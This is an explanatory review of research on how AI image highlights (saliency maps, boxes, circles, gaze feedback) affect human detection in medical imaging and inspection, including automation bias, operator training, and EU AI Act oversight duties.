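Müller separates tasks about the AI system from tasks about the image. AI-focused tasks include predicting a classifier's output or judging whether it relies on something irrelevant, such as a caption. In image-focused tasks, people decide what the picture shows, as inspectors and radiologists do. Maps often helped in AI-focused tasks, especially in exposing a biased classifier. When people classified images themselves, maps showed few benefits, mostly in studies with weak comparisons, such as random guessing.

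A saliency map shows which parts of an image were important to the network's output, but not what the network detected there. This is little help to people who already know where to look. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces, and neither good nor distorted maps changed their accuracy. Presumably they could find the wrinkles easily but had trouble converting them into an age.

In AI-focused tasks, maps mainly helped when the AI output was wrong, because they could expose the error, but in image-focused tasks they helped only when the output was right. In one medical study, maps helped doctors diagnose a disease that was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

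Researchers deliberately varied the highlighting method in 79.4% of the studies and AI accuracy in only 13.2%, so the method had many more chances to show an effect. This makes it hard to judge which matters more by counting the studies in which each changed the results (52.9% for the method and 20.6% for AI accuracy). Few studies included more than one task, so the influence of the task appears only when one compares studies. Müller's conclusion rests on such comparisons, which require judgement. The method can still matter, since about 18 of the 38 studies with several versions of saliency maps found differences between them, while 9 found none.

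The review provides little evidence about boxes around suspected targets. It excluded simulated highlights, and therefore the chocolate experiments, and none of the target-detection studies Müller found had a condition that showed AI output without a map. Müller expects highlights to be more useful for finding targets, because people doing that task need to know where to look.

#### Two studies of brain scans

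*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI output and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The difference between the last two figures is about 7 of 875 readings and could be due to chance.

Annotations looked more useful when readers searched for bleeding inside the skull. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees read 50 head CT scans three times: without AI, with an AI verdict, and with a verdict plus annotations on the scan. With annotations, participants were less likely to reject correct advice and performed better, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. *The Lancet Digital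 Health* published the trial in 2026.

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for correct, annotated advice compared with no AI. An odds ratio of that size would raise a doctor's accuracy from 80% to 88%. The ratio combines the effects of the verdict and the annotations, and it excludes cases in which the advice was wrong. The annotated advice did not save a significant amount of time.

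Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice. This may be partly because 80% of the advice was correct. On 50 scans, a doctor who rejected 15% of the correct advice would make 6 errors, while one who followed half of the wrong advice would make 5. Rejecting correct advice can therefore cause more errors in total even if each piece of wrong advice is much more likely to mislead.

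### How accurate the marks have to be

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance. Whether marks are worthwhile overall depends on how often this happens. Suppose a system marks a share s of all targets. Operators find g percentage points more of the marked targets than they would unaided, and c points fewer of the others. Then:

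net change = s × g − (1 − s) × c

British mammogram readers lost 32 points on cancers the system missed. With c = 32 points and s = 0.9, the marks do more good than harm only if the gain g exceeds 0.1 × 32 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.6 points. The table gives this break-even gain for other values. The 15-point loss in the table is roughly what the nine Dutch radiologists lost when they saw the marks from the start.

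| Share of targets marked | Gain needed if c = 32 | Gain needed if c = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 95% | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Neither value of c is reliable. The 32 points come from a small test set enriched with cancers and AI errors, and the Dutch figure could be due to chance. The formula also ignores false marks on healthy patients.

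It also treats c as fixed, although people may search less when they trust a system more, which would raise c. But c would have to rise a lot to cancel out an improvement in the system. If s rises from 0.9 to 0.95, c would have to more than double, to about 68 points, to keep the break-even gain at 3.6 points.

### Circles, arrows and heatmaps

A circle can do more than show people where to look. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) tested this with radiology residents and faint simulated tumours. Two short lines on a blank screen first showed the residents which spot to judge. Then the X-ray appeared for a fifth of a second, in some trials with a circle around the spot. Half of the X-rays had no tumour, and the researchers circled spots on those as well, so a circle did not indicate whether a tumour was present.

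Residents who searched the whole X-ray for 15 seconds without any cue did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The lines raised the AUC to 0.61, and the lines and circle together raised it to 0.77. In a second experiment, another four residents also did better with the circle, even when they had two seconds to look at the spot.

The residents already knew where to look, so the circle must have helped in some other way. Krupinski and colleagues think it separates the spot from the ribs and blood vessels that compete with it. Their other experiments support this. Detection improved as they hid more of the surrounding image, and the residents' fixations were closer together and landed more accurately on the tumour when there was a circle.

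The same separation seems to make people worse at noticing what lies outside the circle. People detected tumours placed just outside it less well than tumours inside it. The luggage and chocolate experiments with misplaced boxes suggest that people would have detected the outside tumours better with no circle, although the tumour comparison alone doesn't show this.

An incomplete outline isn't an obvious solution. Krupinski and colleagues describe a follow-up in which cues such as dashed circles helped people find more tumours but led to more false reports than complete circles. That result concerns reports at the cued spot, so dashed circles might still do less harm elsewhere in the image.

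#### Cues that are too easy to follow

*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested 56 people as they looked for an object among 48 in a room. Some searched unaided, and others wore an augmented-reality headset that displayed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map of its location or a picture of it. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials. The arrow and map were more effective than the picture, but when cues were wrong, people blindly followed the most effective one more often than the others. The experiment shows the risk of a compelling cue but not of a closed shape, because none of the cues was an outline.

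The researchers' model of search helps to explain how much a better cue can save. If people check objects one by one, they find the target on average after checking half of the others:

search time = a + n × T ÷ 2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to check one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue reduces the total to a + T. In an earlier experiment, a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.29 seconds, so people with a perfect cue needed about 4.9 seconds, nearly all of it for confirming and responding. They could save much more time only by skipping the confirmation, but confirming the target protects them from a wrong cue.

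#### How people judge saliency maps

The way a saliency map is displayed can change whether people think it fits the picture. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether Grad-CAM maps were well aligned with an object, showing the maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that marked only whether each area exceeded a cut-off. People's judgements depended on the display, and they seemed to use the additional detail in heatmaps and contours.

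People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little, so an operator may find a loose box more convincing than a tight one, even though it leaves more to inspect. However, Zhao and colleagues measured judgements of fit, not search speed or accuracy.

A single display may not suit everyone. Müller's review includes a study of radiologists who diagnosed fractures with different kinds of heatmap. The more experienced radiologists did better with fine detail than with broad patches, while the less experienced did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present.

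The evidence more consistently supports showing what the network found as well as where. In every study in the review that added concepts or similar example images to a saliency map, the combination helped more than the map alone. The skin-lesion system that named features took a similar approach, though its effect on accuracy was small.

### Which findings to mark

A detector gives each suspicious area a score, and the software marks those that score above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false marks but leaves more real targets unmarked. If operators treat an unmarked image as reassuring, they may be less likely to find those targets than they would be without AI.

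The formula for the net change shows how much a higher threshold could reduce the gain in detection. If g is 6.1 points, as for the highest-scoring cancers in the first Dutch mammography study, and c is 32, marking 90% of targets raises detection by 2.3 points overall. If a higher threshold reduces the share marked to 85%, the gain falls to 0.4 points. The higher threshold would improve detection only if having fewer false marks made operators respond better to correct marks, raising g to at least 8.3 points, or reduced the harm from missing marks. It could still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as fewer unnecessary recalls.

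This example assumes that a low-scoring mark helps as much as a high-scoring one, which is doubtful. The British readers may even have found low scores reassuring. The best test would be experiments that change only the threshold. Müller's review includes one indirect result from chess, where one type of saliency map helped experienced players choose moves, while two others made their choices worse because they highlighted either too few or too many positions.

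#### Suppressing brief boxes

For colonoscopy, Troya and colleagues proposed, but did not test, hiding false boxes that last only a moment. Software can't predict how long a box will last, so it would have to delay every box, including the correct ones.

A half-second delay might be acceptable. In one experiment, a box delayed by that much would typically still have appeared 1.3 seconds before people pressed the button. But readers of virtual fly-throughs first looked at a polyp after only about 0.6 seconds, even without marks. A delayed box would come too late to guide their eyes, although it could still persuade them to take the polyp seriously. The delay could also leave polyps unmarked if they cross the screen very quickly.

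### When the marks appear

Highlights shown from the start can shorten the operator's first search but also narrow it, while those shown after an unaided judgement can only prompt the operator to look again.

Marks shown on request often work like marks that appear only after the reader has searched the image, because the Dutch radiologists and the dentists usually seem to have searched it before switching the marks on. In the later Dutch experiment, the system missed some women's cancers. Radiologists called back somewhat more of these women when the marks were on request than when they were visible from the start, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

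HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment on skin disease that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. People relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment. The article suggests that software should make users commit to an initial diagnosis before showing them any AI output. It also reports that clinicians performed best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. DHInsights, apparently describing the same study, reports that the difference in physicians' accuracy was not significant, and that explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

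Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In the online experiment on student dropouts, participants chose first but still switched in 34% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them.

Having people judge before they see the AI's judgement also doesn't ensure that they accept good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports results from over 300 medical professionals who worked in this order. Their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points on average, and the more common and serious problem was that they rejected useful advice. All of them judged first, so the results can't show whether they would have accepted more of it in a different order.

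The benefit can be much larger for difficult cases. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (air trapped around the lung), emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when AI acted as a second reader. The best timing may therefore depend on what operators usually get wrong. Early marks can help if operators often fail to look at targets, while later marks can help those who look at targets but dismiss them to reconsider, without narrowing their initial search.

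### Showing when the system is unsure

A saliency map doesn't show how confident the system is. In one study in Müller's review, maps made people agree more with uncertain predictions and less with confident ones, the opposite of what a designer would want. In another study, maps that included information about their own uncertainty worked better than standard maps.

General accuracy figures may not help much either. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Knowing the system's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but seeing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong. This makes sense because a system that is 95% accurate overall may be much worse on one unusual type of image. Participants did not report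 understanding the system any better.

#### Telling radiologists to rely on themselves

Another approach is to give AI guidance only where it is reliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram system that sorts cases into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, where radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

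The gain is large, but specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. Readers can raise sensitivity without changing AUC by recalling more patients, though specificity would then normally fall. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are needed.

The reported negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who have no cancer, was 94.6% with the three zones and 66.4% without AI, but these figures also come from an unusual mix of cases. In a screening population where 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader with a sensitivity of 61.7% would miss only one or two of the four, and well over 99% of cleared women would have no cancer. Even if the gain in sensitivity were real, it would therefore improve the negative predictive value very little in screening.

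The zones apply to whole cases, so the study doesn't show what happens if software withholds an individual low-confidence mark. Doing this without telling the operator could be dangerous, because the operator may conclude that the system found nothing. A message that the system has no reliable result for the image would avoid that misunderstanding, but it may not make the operator search more carefully.

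#### Assigning cases to people or to AI

A more radical proposal is to stop combining human and AI judgement for most cases. The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar studied how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI system both find a shadow suspicious because a rib crosses a blood vessel there, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

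The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or AI alone, and rarely to both. Dividing cases this way would remove the risk that marks narrow the radiologist's search, but also the chance that they prompt a useful second look. The conclusion depends on how the radiologists in the experiment used AI predictions, so a display that helped them use the predictions better could change it.

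### Displays that respond to the operator's gaze

The best-known experiments with eye tracking highlighted the places where radiologists had looked longest, though software could instead highlight the areas an operator has not inspected. Krupinski and colleagues describe the method, which Kundel's team tested in 1990. A radiologist searched a chest X-ray while a computer recorded every spot the radiologist looked at for more than a second. The computer then circled those spots, and the radiologist looked again.

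The method targeted tumours that radiologists had looked at extensively but not reported, which made up about 65% of the misses. Radiologists looked at areas with a missed tumour for an average of 2.44 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for areas without one. The circles raised correct reports by 20% and reduced false ones by 27% compared with a second look without them.

The gaze data may not have been necessary. When the researchers repeated the experiment and simply circled places likely to contain tumours, performance improved by 21%. Detection software can now choose such places without an eye tracker. But gaze feedback doesn't depend on the software recognising the target, so it could prompt a second look at a tumour that the AI system missed, provided the radiologist's gaze had rested there.

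A display that highlights uninspected areas would address a different kind of miss, in which the operator never looks at the target. It should help in the chocolate task, where people shown a misplaced box often never looked at the fault. It would help less in mammography, where radiologists had looked at most of the cancers they missed. Designers would also have to set how much of the image each fixation counts as covering, and a display that required complete coverage could waste the time of experts who know which areas to skip.

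Gaze is even harder to use for judging what an operator is thinking. *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 54 people as they checked factual claims without AI, with correct AI advice and with incorrect AI advice. The researchers trained models to predict people's confidence and mental effort from these movements. The relationship between gaze and these states changed with the type of advice, and models trained on all the data together did not work consistently across conditions. The researchers also trained a separate model for each condition, but choosing the right one would require information about whether the AI's advice was correct, and software with that information could correct the advice instead.

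## Training people to work with highlights

Training could teach operators what a highlight means, which errors to expect and how to keep up their own search. More evidence exists on errors than on the other two topics. In experiments with a simulated life-support system, students who had experienced an automation failure were more likely to catch the next one than students who had only been told that failures could happen. The experience seemed to help only with the kind of failure they had already seen.

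It is uncertain how far this applies to reading images. The eye-tracking studies of AI in chocolate inspection, mammography, chest X-rays and colonoscopy tested displays, and none compared operators who had trained on the system's errors with those who had not.

### Knowing what a highlight means

In the chocolate task, people who found nothing inside the red box often passed a mould that the AI system had correctly flagged. An instructor could explain that the system can flag a mould correctly but put the box in the wrong place, so people should check the other 80 bars even if they find nothing inside the box. Müller and colleagues did not test whether such a lesson helps.

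In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether people who know more about AI use heatmaps differently. They recruited 54 people on a college campus to use TraffickCam, a search engine that helps human trafficking investigators identify hotel rooms in photographs. The system returns the most similar rooms from a large database, and the user decides which match. Half the participants could also press a button for a heatmap of the regions that made two pictures similar.

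The heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy, speed or confidence. Participants submitted a ranked list of hotels and scored 1 if the correct hotel came first, ½ if it came second, and 0 if it was missing. On the two hard photographs, they averaged 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without. The researchers excluded seven people who never pressed the heatmap button, more than a quarter of the participants who had the button and completed most of the tasks. This weakens the random assignment, because it compares people who chose to use heatmaps with everyone in the other group.

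To measure AI literacy, Wazzan and colleagues asked participants beforehand how they thought reverse image search works, and classified them as knowledgeable or not based on their answers. The 21 knowledgeable participants did better on the hard photographs than the other 24. Among participants who had heatmaps, the knowledgeable ones opened them about half as often as the others (4.2 times on average, compared with 7.9), and several said they used them to confirm a match they had already found.

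Looking at the photograph first and checking the heatmap afterwards is a sensible habit to teach, but the study doesn't show that it made people more accurate. The knowledgeable group's lead was larger without heatmaps (a median score of 1.0 against 0.37) than with them (1.0 against 0.75), so it can't have come mainly from reading heatmaps better. The statistical test also treated each person's two hard photographs as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. And the researchers measured knowledge instead of teaching it, so the knowledgeable group may have done better because people who can explain reverse image search are more practised at searching for images.

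### Meeting failures in practice

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about these misses. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. The published percentages imply that eight of the ten students who had only been warned overlooked this fault, compared with two of the eleven whose training had included misses.

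When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, about one in five students in each group overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned as much from a single miss during the test as the second had from the training. In breast screening, however, a reader may not find out about a missed cancer for a year or more, if ever. Training can let readers experience the aid's misses without harming a patient.

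The training did not protect the students from a wrong diagnosis. The aid named the wrong cause for the last fault, and 17 of the 23 students whose data the researchers used ordered the wrong repair. The proportions were similar in both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which students encountered wrong diagnoses but no misses. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

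If operators of image-reading software learn in the same way, practising on AI misses won't prepare them for misplaced highlights. Trainers could easily leave misplaced highlights out, because a list of wrong AI verdicts does not include them. To find them, trainers would have to compare the position of each highlight with that of the target.

#### How long the protection lasts

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used the same simulation with 88 students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

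| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, one earlier failure reduced acceptance of the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, but nearly all of the difference came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts.

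The students' checking was more encouraging. Over a two-hour session, those who had met an early failure looked up 97.4% of the information needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered, but they did not check less. Employers may therefore not learn how carefully operators check a system by asking how much they trust it.

#### Checking without taking anything in

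Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed. When Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation and questioned them, four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a gas flow as normal when it had been much too low.

An earlier experiment in the same paper found a similar pattern. Of 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted it did not slow down.

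These students looked at the evidence, so a trainer who recorded only that would have approved of them. Trainers might get better results by having trainees write down what they see in a highlighted area before accepting or rejecting the highlight, but these experiments did not test that.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey's later experiment found that training greatly reduced the bias, so their conclusion is too pessimistic if it means that training is useless. But training didn't eliminate the bias, since two of the 44 students who had met a failure still accepted the next one.

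#### How many errors to show

Ordinary practice may not include a single example of a rare error. Suppose one image in 200 has a misplaced highlight. A trainee who reads 100 images then has only a 39% chance of meeting one:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Raising the chance to 95% would take about 600 images. Trainers therefore need to add errors deliberately, but this makes the system seem worse than it is. Trainees may then reject too much correct advice, which was the more serious mistake in Gaube and colleagues' study of brain scans.

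Telling trainees the real error rate might correct that impression. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment in which people looked for underwater mines with an automated detector. Those who knew its false alarm rate trusted it more. Their tendency to report a mine also stayed about the same whether the detector raised few false alarms or many, while it shifted among people who didn't know the rate. This shows that information about errors can change how people respond, but not that it helps them find more mines.

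Feedback on performance doesn't guarantee that people will adjust their trust when a system's reliability changes, either. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants received immediate feedback while the reliability of an automated aid changed. Their trust did not follow the changes, and they performed worse when the aid was less reliable. Operators may therefore need new practice cases after a software update. The British mammogram readers, for example, seem to have carried expectations from one trial into a set of films to which those expectations no longer applied.

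### Steering an endoscopist's gaze with a tone

Operators can know all of a system's typical errors and still search too little of the image. The EYE-SIGHT trial in Japan, which AGA summarises, tried to change how operators search. In the trial, 18 endoscopists examined 400 patients at four institutions. An eye tracker on the monitor followed each endoscopist's gaze as they withdrew the camera. Software divided the screen into a 5-by-5 grid and treated the 16 outer cells as the edge.

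For a random half of the patients, the endoscopist heard a high tone when looking at the edge and a low warning tone when looking elsewhere. For the other patients, the tone was continuous and did not depend on gaze.

| Measure | Continuous tone | Gaze feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze at the edge | 25.8% | 33.7% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 39.2% | 53.3% |
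| Patients with at least one polyp found | 47.2% | 66.5% |
| Observation time | 8.0 min | 8.4 min |

Endoscopists found 41% more adenomas per colonoscopy with the feedback. They took only 5% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The edge makes up 64% of the grid, and the endoscopists looked at it 40% as much as random looking would predict without the feedback and 53% as much with it. Looking at the edge less than random looking would predict isn't necessarily a fault, since they also have to watch where the camera is going.

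#### Did the change in gaze cause the extra finds?

The endoscopists knew when they were receiving feedback and may have tried harder in other ways. They may also have steered the camera differently, for example towards something they had noticed at the edge. The trial is good evidence that the feedback improved detection, but it can't show how much of the gain came from gaze alone.

The results for individual endoscopists support a role for gaze. Edge gaze and adenoma detection improved only among those who had looked at the edge less than 26% of the time before the feedback. Part of this improvement could be chance, if some of the first measurements were unusually low, but it makes sense that feedback helps most where there is a habit to correct. Radiologists also differed widely in how they searched with AI marks, so training those who search fastest and most narrowly first might be more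 efficient than giving everyone the same course.

The medical benefit is less certain. The feedback helped endoscopists find more flat adenomas and more adenomas of 5 to 9 mm, but it didn't increase the number of advanced adenomas they found. All the endoscopists already had an adenoma detection rate of at least 25%, so the trial can't show how much the feedback would help those with lower rates.

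#### Which part of the edge matters

An earlier trial, *Optimal visual gaze pattern of endoscopists for improving adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Nagai, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2024), reported a much larger effect. It divided 189 patients into a control group and three groups with gaze feedback, each with a different grid. A finer grid has a narrower edge, so the endoscopist has to look further out. With a 6 by 6 grid, endoscopists found 1.82 adenomas per colonoscopy, compared with 0.59 in the control group. This threefold difference is likely to be an overestimate because the groups each had fewer than 50 patients. EYE-SIGHT's estimate is more reliable because it had 400 patients.

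In *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) analyzed 158 colonoscopies that five experienced endoscopists had performed in the earlier trial. They excluded the time spent examining and treating polyps, then compared the 83 colonoscopies in which endoscopists found an adenoma with the 75 in which they did not.

| Measure | Adenoma found | None found |
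|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze at the whole edge | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| Share of gaze in the bottom row | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| Average eye movement per 30 milliseconds | 29.9 pixels | 33.3 pixels |

The difference for the whole edge could be due to chance, but the difference for the bottom row was significant, which fits the earlier evidence in favour of looking along the bottom of the screen. A tone that rewards looking at any part of the edge may therefore be less precise than it could be. However, Ishibashi and colleagues compared patients who also differed in other ways, such as sex (63% of those with an adenoma were men, compared with 41% of the others). The researchers adjusted for sex and several other differences, but their analysis can't show that looking at the bottom row causes endoscopists to find more adenomas.

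In the Japanese data, endoscopists moved their eyes less in the colonoscopies where they found adenomas. This weakens the argument that AI boxes must worsen the search because people's eyes travel less. A slow, steady gaze can be part of a good search, so trainers should not simply encourage people to move their eyes more.

#### From a live tone to a lasting habit

The EYE-SIGHT feedback was closer to a live aid than to a training course, because the tone sounded throughout the withdrawal. The published results don't show whether endoscopists kept looking at the edge once the tone was off. A follow-up could record their gaze and detection rates for several weeks without it. If the habit lasted, this kind of practice might also help endoscopists who have become used to AI and find fewer adenomas on days without it.

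The trial did not test AI highlights either. A box may pull the gaze towards the centre of the screen while the tone pulls it towards the edge. Researchers could test whether the two conflict by assigning patients to boxes, gaze feedback, both or neither.

A rule about the edge would make little sense for mammograms and chocolate moulds, because targets can appear anywhere. Feedback would instead have to point out the areas the operator had not searched.

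### What EU law asks of human oversight

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, are relevant to such training. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, the organisations that use them. The table describes Articles 14 and 26 as adopted in 2024 and Article 4 as amended in 2026.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
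|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

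Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy*. It originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened that duty in July 2026, on the grounds that strict requirements did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

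The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas). Under the 2024 Act, the 2028 group includes diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device. A system that only looks for cosmetic faults in chocolate would probably not count as high-risk, but Article 4 would still apply to the factory that uses it.

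Article 4 lets organisations choose how they train people. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law prescribes no standard course or certificate. The regulator recommends keeping records of the training and suggests starting with the basics of AI and ending with training for particular roles. Practice with a system's typical errors would fit into that last stage, but the regulator does not list it.

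#### When instruction is the only measure

The experiments suggest that meeting these duties with a presentation on automation bias and a signed attendance sheet would give weak protection. Bahner and colleagues had warned all their students to cross-check the aid, yet eight of the ten who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Huegli and colleagues had told all the airport screeners that frames could be misplaced, yet screeners who saw such frames missed more knives. One of the three chest radiologists followed nearly every wrong box despite knowing that the system made errors. These studies had no group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat, but they did not prevent these errors.

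Eye tracking is not a sufficient test of compliance either. It could usefully identify operators who never look beyond the highlight, but not those who look at the evidence without taking it in, or who see a cancer and dismiss it because the software did not mark it.

A better test is to give operators cases with known answers, including AI misses and misplaced highlights, and compare their decisions with and without the AI output. This takes many cases. Suppose a radiologist finds 70% of the cancers that a system misses when working alone, and 40% with the AI output. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test, an organisation would need this many cancers in each condition:

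n ≈ 7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.3² ≈ 39

The British mammography study had 14 such cancers, which was enough to reveal a problem across ten readers but not to certify each reader. Most clinics would struggle to collect 39 examples of their own system's misses, let alone the 78 needed to avoid showing anyone the same case twice. More realistically, they could pool cases with other clinics and test their readers as a group. If the group missed many more cancers with the AI output than without it, a clinic would have good reason to change the training or the display, even if every reader had completed the course.
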